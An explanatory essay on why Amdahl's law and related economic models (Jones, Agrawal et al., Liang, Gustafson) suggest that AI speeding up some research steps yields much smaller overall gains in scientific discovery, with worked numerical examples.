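# Amdahl's Law and AI-Accelerated Research: Why Speeding Up Some Steps May Not Speed Up Discovery

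## The argument and the arithmetic behind it

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. The part that stays slow limits the total speedup. Scientists and forecasters now apply the same reasoning to research that uses artificial intelligence (AI). AI tools do some research work many times faster than people can. According to this argument, discovery as a whole will speed up far less, because research projects also include work that the tools hardly affect.

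In an ordinary experimental project, a group reads the literature, settles on an idea, writes code or a protocol, runs experiments, judges the results, writes a paper and gets it through review, with meetings, approvals and hand-overs throughout. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists what AI automates in biomedical research: searching the literature, drawing hypotheses from published findings, analysing data, modelling and editing text. Much slower work remains, such as breeding mice over many months, recruiting clinical participants over years, and waiting 12 to 18 months from grant submission to award.

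A step or input is a bottleneck when it limits the whole process and more of the others cannot make up for it. In the essay *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the turbulence researcher Duraisamy divides the obstacles to discovery into five kinds: insight, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification and regulation. Duraisamy thinks AI relieves mainly the first two, and some of the experiments and verification.

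### From computers to a formula

Gene Amdahl, then an engineer at IBM, made the original argument at a computing conference in 1967. Others had been predicting for a decade that single computers had reached their limits and that real advances would come from connecting many of them. Amdahl (1967) replied that about 40% of the instructions executed in production runs were "data management housekeeping", a fraction that had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping appeared to be sequential, with each operation waiting for the one before, so extra processors would not speed it up. A machine built for one special purpose might halve the housekeeping, but Amdahl thought it highly improbable that anyone could cut it to a third. Even then, this overhead alone would limit the whole machine to five to seven times the sequential rate. Amdahl concluded that effort on parallel processing was wasted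 unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

The 1967 paper has no equations. *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2007) gives the modern version of the law, which covers any improvement to any part of a computation. Deriving it for a research project takes a few lines.

Let the project take time T. Let f be the accelerated share, meaning the fraction of T that goes to steps which a tool speeds up, and let s be the task speedup, meaning how many times faster those steps go with the tool. The other steps still take (1 − f)T. The accelerated steps used to take fT and now take fT/s. Dividing the old total by the new one cancels T and leaves

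speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero. Even an infinitely fast tool leaves the project with a maximum speedup of

ceiling = 1 / (1 − f)

Amdahl's figures fit this. If housekeeping is 40% of the work, the maximum speedup is 1/0.4, or 2.5 times. Halving the housekeeping raises the maximum to 5 times, and cutting it to a third of its original size raises it to 7.5. The limit matters even when the slow share is tiny. Hill and Marty calculate that 1,024 processors make a program that is 99% parallel run at most 91 times faster.

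A hypothetical research project lasts 52 weeks. Reading, coding and writing take 20 weeks, and experiments, review and coordination take the other 32. An AI tool speeds up only the first group of steps, so f is 20/52, or about 0.38.

| Task speedup | Reading, coding, writing (weeks) | Everything else (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 32 | 52 | 1.00 |
| 2 times | 10 | 32 | 42 | 1.24 |
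| 10 times | 2 | 32 | 34 | 1.53 |
| Infinite | 0 | 32 | 32 | 1.63 |

The first doubling in speed saves ten weeks. Going from twofold to tenfold saves eight more, and any further improvement of the tool can save at most two. At tenfold, the untouched steps take up 94% of the project's time, so any large gain has to come from them. If the group keeps its tenfold tool and also halves the 32 weeks those steps take, the project takes 18 weeks, which is 2.9 times faster than at the start.

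### Which share to measure

The formula works only if f is a share of elapsed time, but it is easy to use a share of working hours or tasks by mistake. Suppose that in the invented project the experiments run for 22 weeks and need little attention, while review and coordination take 10 weeks. The researchers log 800 hours on reading, coding and writing, 100 hours on tending the experiments and 300 on review and coordination. Two-thirds of their working hours then go to steps that AI speeds up. Using two-thirds as f gives a ceiling of 3, nearly double the true 1.63, because an incubator that runs over the weekend adds to elapsed time but not to working hours. Counting tasks leads to the same kind of error. If 45 of the 60 items on the group's task list are desk work, using 75% as f gives a ceiling of 4, even though one of the remaining items may be a three-month experiment.

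The elapsed time must also lie on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. The project takes as long as this chain. If the group drafts its paper's introduction while the experiments run, the drafting is not part of the 20 weeks, and a tool that does it in a minute won't finish the project sooner. Wang (2026) makes the same point about chip design in *Between Spark and Silicon*. Generating designs faster may save no time if they were already waiting for a mandatory review or a slot on a testing tool.

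Few people have measured f in this sense. Wang gives an example in which speeding up a fifth of the work 20-fold makes the whole 1.235 times faster, but that share is assumed, and Wang warns against reading it as an estimate for real hardware projects.

### Four things that "faster" can mean

Reports of AI's effect on research often give one multiplier without specifying which of four quantities it applies to. The invented project gives a different number for each of the first three and none for the fourth.

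| Measure | What it compares | Invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Task speedup | The time for one research task, without the tool and with it | 10 |
| Labour uplift | How many times faster researchers would have to work unaided to match what they achieve with AI | 2.5 |
| Workflow speedup | The time from question to accepted result, before and after | 1.53 |
| Progress speedup | The rate at which a field's results or capabilities advance, compared with an earlier rate | Depends on the rest of the field |

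The 2.5 is how many times as fast people without AI would need to work to finish in 34 weeks. They could speed up the 20 weeks of desk work and the 10 weeks of review and coordination, but not the 22 weeks of experiments. Working 2.5 times as fast would cut those 30 weeks to 12, and adding the 22 weeks of experiments gives 34.

A single project is not enough to calculate progress speedup. Suppose every group in the field needs the same animal facility, and the facility already runs at capacity. If AI speeds up the earlier steps, each group submits its request sooner but then waits longer, and the field completes the same number of projects a year as before.

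Confusing these measures can substantially change a conclusion. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. METR also asked how much the value of their work had increased, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR had expected a gap, because people with AI take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. If the project hardly needs the dashboard, the task speedup is huge but the labour uplift is small. These self-reported estimates can be badly wrong, but the gap between the answers to the two questions is still informative. In a separate analysis of seven of its own technical staff, METR (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5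 to 13 times on tasks done with a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code by itself. The analyst treated those figures as a soft upper limit on the staff's real gain.

*When AI builds itself*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports a widely repeated statistic that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what that implies for research, assuming that coding took half of researchers' time before AI and that AI helped with nothing else. Under these assumptions, a standard economic model gives a labour uplift of 2.83. The model is less restrictive than Amdahl's Law because it lets extra code partly make up for a shortage of other work. After also accounting for computing power, which AI research needs and coding agents do not supply, Kwa estimated that research and development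 went about 1.77 times faster. The eightfold increase in code is more than four times that estimate. Kwa's result is uncertain. Others at METR disagree with the modelling, and the 2.83 figure is too high if AI writes wordier code than people do.

Outsiders sometimes can't tell which quantity a reported productivity figure refers to. Anthropic surveyed its staff about its model Claude Mythos Preview and reported a fourfold productivity gain. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that this could mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, or that the help was worth as much as having every employee work four times as fast. The second quantity is called labour uplift. Redwood Research thought a labour uplift of four was very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the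 value was about 1.55.

### What people use the argument to claim

The argument is mostly a reply to forecasts of very rapid discovery. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes several from the heads of AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects a "golden era for scientific discovery" within ten years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological and medical research into 5 to 10.

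Amodei forecasts a tenfold speedup in progress. If it had to come entirely from finishing the same projects sooner, the formula would require the steps AI doesn't speed up to take no more than a tenth of today's timelines. Blekhman thinks the proportions in biomedicine are closer to the reverse. If literature review and hypothesis generation make up 5% of a project's timeline, which is Blekhman's illustrative figure and not a measured one, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Blekhman concludes that funders and universities should work on grant cycles, ethics approvals and peer review instead of waiting for better models. The 2025 review *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* gives a physical reason to expect the slow share to be large. Automation can speed up liquid handling and data collection, but the underlying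 biological processes often have timescales that nobody can reduce.

Amdahl's law is compatible with AI transforming some sciences, because it allows very large gains where the share of work that AI can't speed up is small. Duraisamy guesses that 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics is insight and routine labour, which AI can address, and this would limit the speedup to 10 times. For commercial aviation, Duraisamy guesses that AI can address perhaps 30% of the bottleneck, which would limit the speedup to about 1.4 times. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also predicts that formal and theoretical fields will speed up first, because software such as Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, has made validation easy.

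Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats human judgement as the slow share. In Liang's model, an AI agent handles routine decisions, but people must still specify the novel ones, where the agent cannot predict what they want. Liang considers this compatible with Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. In Liang's view, AI could speed up the routine part enormously, and the chain of insights connecting one routine phase to the next would explain why the progress takes 5 to 10 years and not 5 to 10 months.

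Forecasts about AI research itself involve much larger speedups, which leave room for much less unaccelerated work. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman (2025) examined a well-known forecast, AI 2027. AI 2027 estimated that AI would make its own research and development 5 times faster at one milestone, 25 and then 250 times faster at later ones, and 2,000 times faster in the end. For a speedup of 2,000, the steps that AI does not accelerate must add up to less than one part in 2,000 of the original work, or about four hours in a year. Newman doubted that anyone could come so close to accelerating every step. In *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, Newman imagines an AI that is vastly superhuman at 150 research activities, moderately superhuman at 40 and not much help with the last 10. If those 10 make up 1% of the workload, progress can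 be at most 100 times faster.

Newman partly conceded in the discussion that followed. The forecast's "superhuman AI researcher" was meant to cover everything that researchers and engineers at an AI company do to improve their systems' research abilities, and Newman had read it more narrowly. Under the broader definition, hardly any human work remains to limit the overall speedup, so the disagreement becomes how soon such a system could exist and whether computing power would limit it.

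### What the argument assumes

Liang describes Amdahl's law as "ultimately just algebra". The law is true whenever its assumptions hold, so any dispute has to be about whether research meets those assumptions.

Amdahl's Law assumes that a project involves the same work with AI as before, done to the same standard, and that every step AI doesn't speed up takes as long as it used to. These assumptions fail if a group spends the weeks it saves on extra analyses, or if its reviewers now have three times as much code to check. Duraisamy adds that the proportions of accelerated and unaccelerated work might also shift if AI crossed some threshold of ability.

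The formula assumes the steps run one after another, so their durations add up. Groups that overlap their steps, or run several projects at once, can get a larger or smaller speedup from a tool than the formula predicts.

The arithmetic also assumes that one kind of work can't replace or reduce another. In the 52-week project, simulations don't replace any experiments, and choosing experiments better doesn't reduce the number the group has to run. AI 2027 based part of its case on that kind of replacement. It argued that an AI with very good judgement about which experiments to run could more than double the pace of research, even if it ran none of them any faster. Newman accepted that this can happen but doubted that it could make up for every slow step.

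## Economic models of research as a set of linked tasks

Amdahl's law assumes that every slow step has a fixed length. But a research group can often shorten a step by spending more on it, and the money that AI saves on coding might pay for another technician. Economic models of research allow for this, and they also express the strength of bottlenecks as a quantity that researchers can try to estimate.

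### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, considers a laboratory, company or public institute with a fixed budget that wants to improve some outcome as fast as possible. The outcome can be as narrow as the structure of one protein or as broad as human longevity. The research consists of many tasks. Machines, which include AI, microscopes, centrifuges and all other equipment, do a share γ of the tasks, and people do the rest.

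Let r be the output of a task. The model's production function, the rule that turns work on tasks into progress, is

rate of progress = K × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ), with θ below zero

K covers everything else that affects the rate, including how far the field has already come. The bottleneck parameter θ sets the type of average. At θ = 1 it would be the ordinary average, so a surplus of one kind of work could make up for a shortage of another. Lower values give more weight to the tasks with the least output. At minus infinity, the task with the least output alone determines the average.

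Jones's main examples use θ = −1, which gives the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of the numbers' reciprocals. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) showed how strongly the less productive tasks hold down this average. If every task in a cancer project has a productivity of 1, and half of them become infinitely productive, the harmonic mean rises only to 2. Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a computer's parts in the same way.

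The laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine costs less per unit of output than a person would. It then divides its budget between machines and people so as to make the fastest progress. Under these conditions, the effect of better machines depends on θ and on the machine spending share s, the fraction of the budget that doesn't go on labour. If all the machines become λ times as productive, progress speeds up by

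(1 − s + s/λ^b)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in American and OECD data, so Jones usually sets s to one third. With θ = −1, b is 1/2 and the outer exponent is −2. Machines ten times as productive then make progress 1.68 times as fast, and machines 100 times as productive make it 2.04 times as fast. Infinitely productive machines make it (2/3)^−2, or 2.25, times as fast.

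Even that overstates AI's effect, because the non-labour third of the budget also pays for buildings, materials, telescopes and particle accelerators. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and the other half stay unchanged, infinitely good AI multiplies the rate of progress by 1.44.

### Why the ceiling is higher than Amdahl's

With an accelerated share of one third, Amdahl's law gives a ceiling of 1.5. Jones's 2.25 is 1.5 squared, and an example shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose machines do half of a laboratory's tasks and people do the other half. Each machine task has an output of 2, each human task has an output of 1, and machines take up a third of the budget.

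| Situation | Machine-task output | Human-task output | Harmonic mean | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Infinitely good machines, same budget split | Infinite | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Infinitely good machines, whole budget spent on people | Infinite | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |

Better machines alone multiply the rate of progress by 1.5, the speedup given by Amdahl's Law. The laboratory also no longer needs to spend anything on machine tasks, so it can move that third of its budget to human tasks. Those tasks then get 1.5 times as much labour as before, which multiplies the rate of progress by 1.5 again.

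The second gain is available only if money can speed up the slow tasks. Jones assumes that a laboratory can hire more researchers at the going wage because research is only about 3% of the economy. That is reasonable for one laboratory, but a whole field that tried to expand its staff by half might not find enough trained people, and wages would rise.

Some slow tasks also take a fixed time no matter how much a group spends on them. Extra money lets a group breed more mice at once, but each generation takes as long as before. The field may still progress faster by running more projects in parallel. However, Amdahl's law limits the workflow speedup of each project, with the share measured in elapsed time, not spending.

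### When AI takes over human tasks

In the model, gains can be much larger if AI also takes over work that people do now. Let ρ be the fraction of today's human tasks that stays with people. With infinitely good machines, θ = −1 and a machine spending share of one third, the ceiling is (2ρ/3)^−2. If the remaining human tasks received no extra money, the ceiling would be the square root of that, (2ρ/3)^−1.

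| Human tasks that AI takes over | Jones's ceiling | Ceiling if remaining human tasks get no extra money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 9 | 3 |
| 90% | 225 | 15 |

A tenfold gain, which is Jones's threshold for "transformative" AI and about what Amodei forecasts for biology, therefore requires AI to take over roughly half of human research tasks. If AI takes over only slightly more than half, the machines have to be almost infinitely productive. At 60%, they need to be about 100 times as productive as today's machines, and at 80%, only about 10 times. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. In his model, even Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems working at 10 to 100 times human speed, would fall short of a tenfold gain if computers couldn't do more than half of today's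 human research tasks.

Automation without better machines has a limited effect too. In Jones's example, machines initially do half of all tasks and account for a third of spending, which implies that a machine does a task for a quarter of what a person would cost. If machines of the same quality took over all the remaining tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. The machines would still cost money to run, even though no human bottleneck would be left.

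The laboratory can reach the figure of 225 only by spending its entire budget on the last tenth of the human tasks, giving each of them 15 times as much labour as before. That might work for tending equipment, but it is much less plausible for deciding what a surprising result means, since 15 times as many people would not decide 15 times faster. The figure also requires every telescope and centrifuge to become infinitely good. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, the ceiling under Jones's formulas is about 18. If extra money also doesn't help the remaining tasks, the ceiling is about 4.

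All these multiples describe the initial jump in the rate of progress. Later gains depend on whether discoveries make further discoveries easier or harder. Jones cites evidence that steady growth has required more and more research effort, in both the overall economy and computer chips, and expects the effect on growth rates to fade over time. Jones also describes a "double bottleneck" in the economy, where slow industries hold back total growth in the same way that slow tasks hold back research.

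Even a modest speedup would matter a great deal. A 1.44-fold speedup would raise annual productivity growth from its historical 1.8% to about 2.6%. Jones calculates that after 150 years, living standards would be about 50 times as high as today's with 2.6% growth, compared with about 15 times with 1.8%.

### Estimating the strength of bottlenecks

The results are very sensitive to θ. For a machine spending share of one third, Jones's formula gives these ceilings when machines become infinitely good and take over no further tasks:

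| θ | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| −2 | 1.8 |
| −1 | 2.25 |
| −0.5 | 3.4 |
| −0.25 | 7.6 |
| 0 | None |

Economists usually estimate θ by comparing cases where the inputs to research differ and seeing how the output changes. Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019) gave individual scientists and inventors an index based on citations, then tested which kind of average of team members' indices best predicted the impact of the team's papers or patents. For a pair with indices of 10 and 2, the ordinary average is 6 and the harmonic mean is 3.3. Team impact was typically close to the harmonic mean, so the less-cited members predicted it better than the more-cited ones. Jones reports that θ was negative in all of the hundreds of fields studied, and about −1 in the median field.

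This evidence comes from differences between people, but the forecasts are about machines that vary in ability. Jones acknowledges this and replies that the same analytic principles apply. Even if they do, the numbers may not carry over. Co-authors often share tasks, so pairing a strong scientist with a weaker one is not the same as doing one task well and another badly. Jones and Ahmadpoor also found that people tend to team up with others of similar impact, so unequal teams are unusual and perhaps unrepresentative. Differences between co-authors are also unlike the change that occurs when a task becomes thousands of times cheaper.

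Jones has other reasons for thinking that θ is low. In many projects one failed part ruins the whole, as when a rocket lacks an engine, which implies a θ of zero or less. Powerful research tools such as statistical software have also not produced an obvious explosion of progress in the fields that use them, but this does not narrow θ down much. If a tool covers tasks that make up 5% of spending and becomes infinitely good, progress rises by 11% at θ = −1 and by 29% at θ = −0.25. These gains would be hard to tell apart in a field's historical record, yet the two values of θ imply very different ceilings for a technology that affects a third of spending or more.

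### Searching better instead of working faster

In Jones's model a better tool produces more output on its own task. It can also reduce the work that other tasks require, and this is central to the model in Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*. They divide research into four stages: generating a question, generating an idea, designing candidates and testing them. A scientific team's productivity is the product of its productivity in each:

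productivity = question × idea × design × testing

The rate of new discoveries is this productivity multiplied by the number of scientists and by the existing stock of ideas.

The stock of ideas matters because new ideas combine old ones. Even 30 ideas allow more than a billion combinations, far too many to examine. Agrawal and colleagues assume that scientists can search only a small part of these, and that this part grows in proportion to the stock of ideas, not exponentially. Judgement about which combinations look promising helps scientists choose which ones to search.

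AI's clearest contribution is in the design stage. Suppose exactly one molecule in a vast collection of N binds to a malfunctioning protein. A team that picks at random has a 1 in N chance of finding it with the first test. An AI model trained on related successes proposes better candidates. If each candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the team should expect to run an average of 1,000 tests. If a better model raises the chance to 1 in 100, the average falls to 100 tests, although each test takes just as long.

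Because the four terms multiply, a tenfold improvement in design makes the whole process ten times as productive, however slow testing is. A tenfold improvement in one of four equally costly tasks speeds up progress only 1.45 times in Jones's model with θ = −1, and 1.29 times under Amdahl's law. The three answers differ so much because the tools do different things. In the drug example, better designs remove nine-tenths of the slow testing, whereas Amdahl's formula keeps the amount of testing fixed.

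This advantage also has limits. The chance of success can't exceed 1, so once the first candidate always works, better design can't improve the result. The economic model assumes that one test shows whether a candidate works, but a molecule that binds to its target still has to be tested for safety and effectiveness. A better AI model can eliminate most of the failed binding tests without changing those later steps.

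Not every field can search this way. Agrawal and colleagues take three conditions for this kind of search from Demis Hassabis. A problem must have too many possibilities to try them all, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data to train a model. Predicting protein structures meets all three, but problems with little data fail the third. Even searches with plenty of data can produce doubtful candidates. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to build a model that screens materials for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Critics argued that the materials it selected bind carbon dioxide poorly. One of the researchers replied that the project had not set out to identify new materials conclusively.

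People still have work in every stage of this model. They decide which anomalies deserve attention, weigh a drug's effectiveness against its safety, and interpret unexpected test results. Agrawal and colleagues assume, rather than derive from the model, that AI will not match human judgement across the full range of scientific tasks for about ten years. They illustrate the gap with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require a solver to infer a rule from a few examples, but AI scores were rising quickly as they wrote. Leading AI models scored no more than about 9% in early 2024, and a specialised system reached 87.5% by the end of that year. On a harder version, the best AI score was 54.2% by January 2026, compared with 60% for an individual person. Agrawal and colleagues expected the gap to keep narrowing but not to disappear across the wide range of areas where human judgement excels.

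### Judgement on new problems as the slow step

Liang puts a formula to the idea that human judgement is the slow share. A project consists of E decisions, and people have to specify the novel ones, a fraction ν of the total. They also check the AI agent's output, correct its mistakes and divide the project into pieces it can handle. Liang assumes that each of these jobs grows in proportion to the size of the project, so

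human effort = (ν + checking + correcting + dividing) × E

A better agent shrinks the four terms in the bracket, but a project twice as large still takes twice as much human effort unless all four reach zero.

Liang ran simulations with invented parameters, in which specifying one decision takes one unit of effort. With a fairly weak agent, people spend 0.38 units per decision when 10% of decisions are novel and 0.84 when 30% are. With a much stronger agent, they spend 0.36 when 30% are novel. In another simulation, the agent correctly infers 99% of what the person wants, and human effort falls to 0.06 units per decision, of which 0.05 is checking. Better guesses would then save almost no effort unless people could also check less.

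Human checking is hard to eliminate because small error rates compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. People therefore have to inspect the work at intervals, and longer projects need more inspections.

The model mostly assumes that human effort grows in proportion to the project, and Liang calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". The assumption can fail if one high-level instruction settles many smaller decisions, or if automated tests and computer-checked proofs remove most of the checking. It could also fail if an agent learned what a person wanted as it worked, because ν could then fall during the project and human effort would grow far more slowly than the project. Liang considers this last case the most likely way for the model to be wrong, but wrote in March 2026 that no current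 system worked like that. Liang also concedes that ν shrinks over the years, as agents improve and once-novel tasks become routine.

Applied to science, the model limits the speedup to about tenfold if 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is the chain of insights between routine phases. Liang assumes these shares rather than measuring them. This limit also assumes that the insights come at human speed. Liang notes that an AI system that thought 100 times faster than a researcher could get through a year's worth of sequential insights in a few days. However, the model leaves out laboratory experiments, clinical trials and regulatory approval, which would add delays that faster thinking can't remove.

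### What the models leave to measurement

In these models, how much AI speeds up research depends on the share of tasks it can do, its cost advantage on them, and how far a shortage of one kind of work holds back the rest. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, it also depends on how much slow testing a better choice of candidates can avoid. The models don't give values for these quantities in a particular field. Jones expects superintelligent AI to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all tasks are cognitive, and perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics, which depend on experiments. Jones bases this contrast on a rough judgement about the tasks in each field and leaves proper estimates to future work.

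Jones suggests using AI benchmarks to get them. For each task in a field, researchers would compare how many correct results a dollar buys from AI and from a person. They could then estimate θ by varying the effort on individual tasks and measuring how the final result changes. PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, comes closest to this proposal. It breaks the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and the best AI system at the time of Jones's paper could complete 21% of them.

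Benchmarks are usually scored by averaging right and wrong answers, which does not suit research made up of linked tasks. If every part of a project has to work, the 2% that a system scoring 98% gets wrong can make the whole project fail. Replicating a published paper also leaves out choosing a question worth asking. Machine learning experiments run on computers, but a similar benchmark for drug development would have to include animal studies and clinical trials, where a single graded task could take years.

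## What changes when steps can overlap, be replaced or be reorganised

Research groups can drop steps, run them side by side or take on larger projects, but Amdahl's formula doesn't account for these changes. The 52-week project from earlier is a baseline for measuring how much they matter. It has 20 weeks of desk work, 22 weeks of experiments and 10 weeks of review and coordination. Doing the desk work ten times faster gives a speedup of 1.53, and the speedup would be 1.63 if desk work took no time at all.

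### Thinking in place of trials

Suppose the 22 weeks consist of 11 two-week experiments, each chosen based on the results of the one before. If better analysis lets the group reach the same answer with five, the experiments take 10 weeks and the whole project takes 22. That is 2.4 times as fast as at the start and well above the ceiling of 1.63, even though each experiment still takes two weeks. If one experiment were enough, the project would still take 14 weeks, because review and coordination take as long as before.

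Some computational research already works this way. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) describes DeepDriveMD, a system that trains an AI model on finished simulations of molecules, uses it to pick out informative molecular shapes, and steers the next simulations accordingly. In other projects, models rank compounds before a compute-heavy simulation or stop runs that look unproductive. Alnasir warns that the component making these choices can become a bottleneck. Simulations produce a lot of training data, whereas a group with 11 slow experiments has little for a model to learn from.

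Careful thinking can also prevent failures. A flawed chip design, for example, may need another production run. Wang cites industry figures showing that wafer fabrication took about 12 weeks on average in 2021, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. In a 2024 industry survey, only 14% of chip projects reported success with their first manufactured version. Suppose a repeat run takes 16 weeks and a design has a 50% chance of needing one. The expected delay is then 8 weeks. If two extra weeks of checking cut that chance to 20%, the expected delay falls to 3.2 weeks. Design takes longer, but the project is 2.8 weeks shorter on average. Wang thinks this kind of saving may outweigh the time saved by every faster step, but has no evidence that current AI agents achieve it.

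Groups may also be able to skip repeated checks. Wang extends the example in which designs come 20 times faster but the whole process speeds up only 1.23 times. Verification takes 70 of the original 100 units of time. If three-quarters of the earlier checks remain valid after a change, and tracking them takes 4 units, the whole process speeds up 3.08 times. If a change affects the whole chip, all the checks must be repeated, and the time spent on tracking lowers the speedup to 1.18 times.

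Participants in online discussions of AI progress have made a more general argument about replacement. Suppose a company's projects need 50 weeks each of two kinds of work, and AI makes one kind 100 times faster. With the old mix of work, a project takes 50.5 weeks, a speedup of 1.98. But the company chose that mix when both kinds of work were slow. Some of the slow work was useful but not necessary, and a large amount of fast work might replace some of the rest. Suppose doing ten times as much fast work lets the company drop half of the slow work. The extra fast work would once have taken 450 weeks but now takes 4.5, and it saves 25 weeks of slow work. A project then takes 5 + 25 = 30 weeks, a speedup of 3.3.

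A slow step is therefore a strict bottleneck only if further progress keeps requiring the same amount of it. Replacing part of the slow work raises the ceiling on the speedup but doesn't remove it. In this example, the remaining 25 weeks of slow work limit the speedup to 4. Jones's model gives the same ceiling for θ = −0.5 if the company doesn't move money between the two kinds of work, while θ = −1 gives Amdahl's ceiling of 2. Jones's evidence from teams of co-authors points to a value near −1, which counts against easy replacement. However, that evidence doesn't measure the kind of replacement in this example.

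### Bigger projects instead of faster ones

In the late 1980s, many computer scientists still doubted that machines with very large numbers of processors were worthwhile, mainly because of Amdahl's law. Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) responded with timings from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. The three programs tested calculated stress in beams, surface waves and unstable fluid flow, and had serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200 for such shares, but Gustafson reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

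Gustafson got these figures by enlarging the problem along with the machine. People who get a faster computer rarely run the same calculation in less time. They use a finer grid or more time steps, until the run takes as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel part of the work grows, while serial jobs such as loading the program take about as long as before. Gustafson credits the resulting formula to a Sandia colleague, Edwin Barsis:

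scaled speedup = s′ + p′ × N

Here N is the number of processors, and s′ and p′ are the shares of time that the parallel machine spends on serial and parallel work. The formula compares the parallel machine's time with the time one processor would need for the same enlarged problem.

A research group could use an AI tool in the same way. If it still spends 20 weeks on desk work with the tenfold tool, it can do work that would have taken 200 weeks without it. The enlarged project takes 52 weeks instead of 232, so the scaled speedup, which reflects the extra work done, is 4.46. But the group still waits 52 weeks for its result, so the workflow speedup for the original question is 1.

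HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) points out that the result also depends on the slow steps growing little or not at all as the project grows. Ten times as many analyses may suggest new experiments, and they give reviewers more to read. The table shows the scaled speedup when the group does ten times as much desk work and the other steps grow too.

| Experiments, review and coordination | With the tool (weeks) | Without it (weeks) | Scaled speedup |
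|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before (32 weeks) | 52 | 232 | 4.46 |
| Twice as much (64 weeks) | 84 | 264 | 3.14 |
| Ten times as much (320 weeks) | 340 | 520 | 1.53 |

If everything grows tenfold, the enlarged project amounts to ten copies of the old one, and the speedup returns to Amdahl's figure of 1.53.

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argues that the two laws are identical, and the research example supports this. Without the tool, the enlarged project would take 232 weeks, 200 of them spent on desk work. Putting that 86% share into Amdahl's formula with a task speedup of 10 gives an overall speedup of 4.46 again. Gustafson's reply therefore leaves the formula unchanged but shows that the accelerated share can vary within a field, because people change what they work on when some of the work takes less time.

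More work doesn't produce proportionally more knowledge, either. The technical report *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) distinguishes doing more work from solving a larger problem, since the work required for many scientific problems grows faster than their size. If the work grows with the cube of the size, doing ten times as much solves a problem only 2.2 times as large. Gustafson's reply is strongest in fields where computation itself produces the answer, such as simulation or mathematics. A laboratory that runs ten times as many analyses on the same 22 weeks of data will probably learn far less than ten times as much.

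### Overlap, fixed slots and queues

Many groups overlap their steps. If the 20 weeks of desk work run alongside the 22 weeks of experiments, the desk work is off the critical path, and a tool that makes it ten times faster doesn't shorten the project.

Overlap can also make the gain larger than the formula predicts. Wang notes that running generation and verification side by side can shorten a project even if the total work stays the same. Suppose the 52-week group used to finish all its experiments before anyone reviewed them. With the tenfold tool, the group can write up each result as it arrives, and half of the review and coordination can happen during the experiments. The project then takes 2 + 22 + 5 = 29 weeks, a speedup of 1.79. Changing the order of the work therefore gives a larger speedup than the formula allows even for an infinitely fast tool.

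When an instrument is available only in fixed slots, faster preparation brings an experiment forward only if the group can use an earlier slot. Suppose a group needs 20 weeks to prepare, and the slots are in weeks 13, 26 and 39. It finishes preparing in week 20 and waits until week 26. A tool that shortens preparation to 14 weeks saves no time overall, because the group still misses the week 13 slot. Shortening preparation to 13 weeks brings the experiment forward by 13 weeks, which is more than the seven weeks saved on preparation. Preparing even faster would not help this group unless the facility offered an earlier slot.

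Speeding up one step can slow a project down if it lengthens the queue for a later step. Suppose a facility can handle 10 requests a month and receives 8. If AI doubles the rate at which groups prepare requests, the facility receives 16, and the backlog grows by 6 a month. After a year, 72 requests are waiting, and a new request waits about seven months. Delays grow even before demand exceeds capacity. In the simplest textbook queue, where requests arrive at random and are handled one at a time, the average wait is 4 times the average handling time when the facility is busy 80% of the time, and 19 times when it is busy 95% of the time.

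Software projects already have backlogs. *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) notes that writing code used to be slower than reviewing it, and that the open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests (proposed code changes) in February 2026. This count doesn't show how much of the backlog AI caused, or how many of the changes were worth reviewing.

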